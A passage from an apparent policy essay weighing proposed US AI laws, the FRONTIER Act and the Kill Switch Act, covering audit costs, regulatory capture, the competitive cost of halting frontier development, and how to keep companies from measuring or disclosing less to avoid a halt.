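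Expensive audits favour companies that can afford them. The FRONTIER Act limits this by tying its heavier duties to revenue and spending on AI, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in a press release would spare smaller innovators. A waiting period could even hurt the company with the newest model, which would have to wait while its rivals caught up. Regulatory capture seems more likely in the details of the law, for instance if companies persuaded Congress to cut the wait to 14 days.

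A halt could also reduce the United States' lead over foreign rivals. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, answers that companies able to monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. The ability to shut agents down may bring those benefits, but an American developer would still lose ground to foreign competitors during a halt. That loss might be worth accepting if the alternative was an uncontrolled model, but it is a strong reason to keep halts short and to seek matching action abroad before extending one.

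The most serious practical objection may be that companies would disclose less. If measuring how much research a model does could trigger a halt, a company would have a reason not to measure it, and officials would have no results to subpoena.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire licensed evaluators and give them access to unredacted records. The evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider a company's voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. These measures would help, but evaluators can look for the wrong thing, and a smaller fine gives a company little reason to disclose if it expects to lose its training run. Congress could make companies less reluctant to report honestly by requiring every large developer to run the same tests, so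 that no company could avoid scrutiny by measuring less than its rivals.
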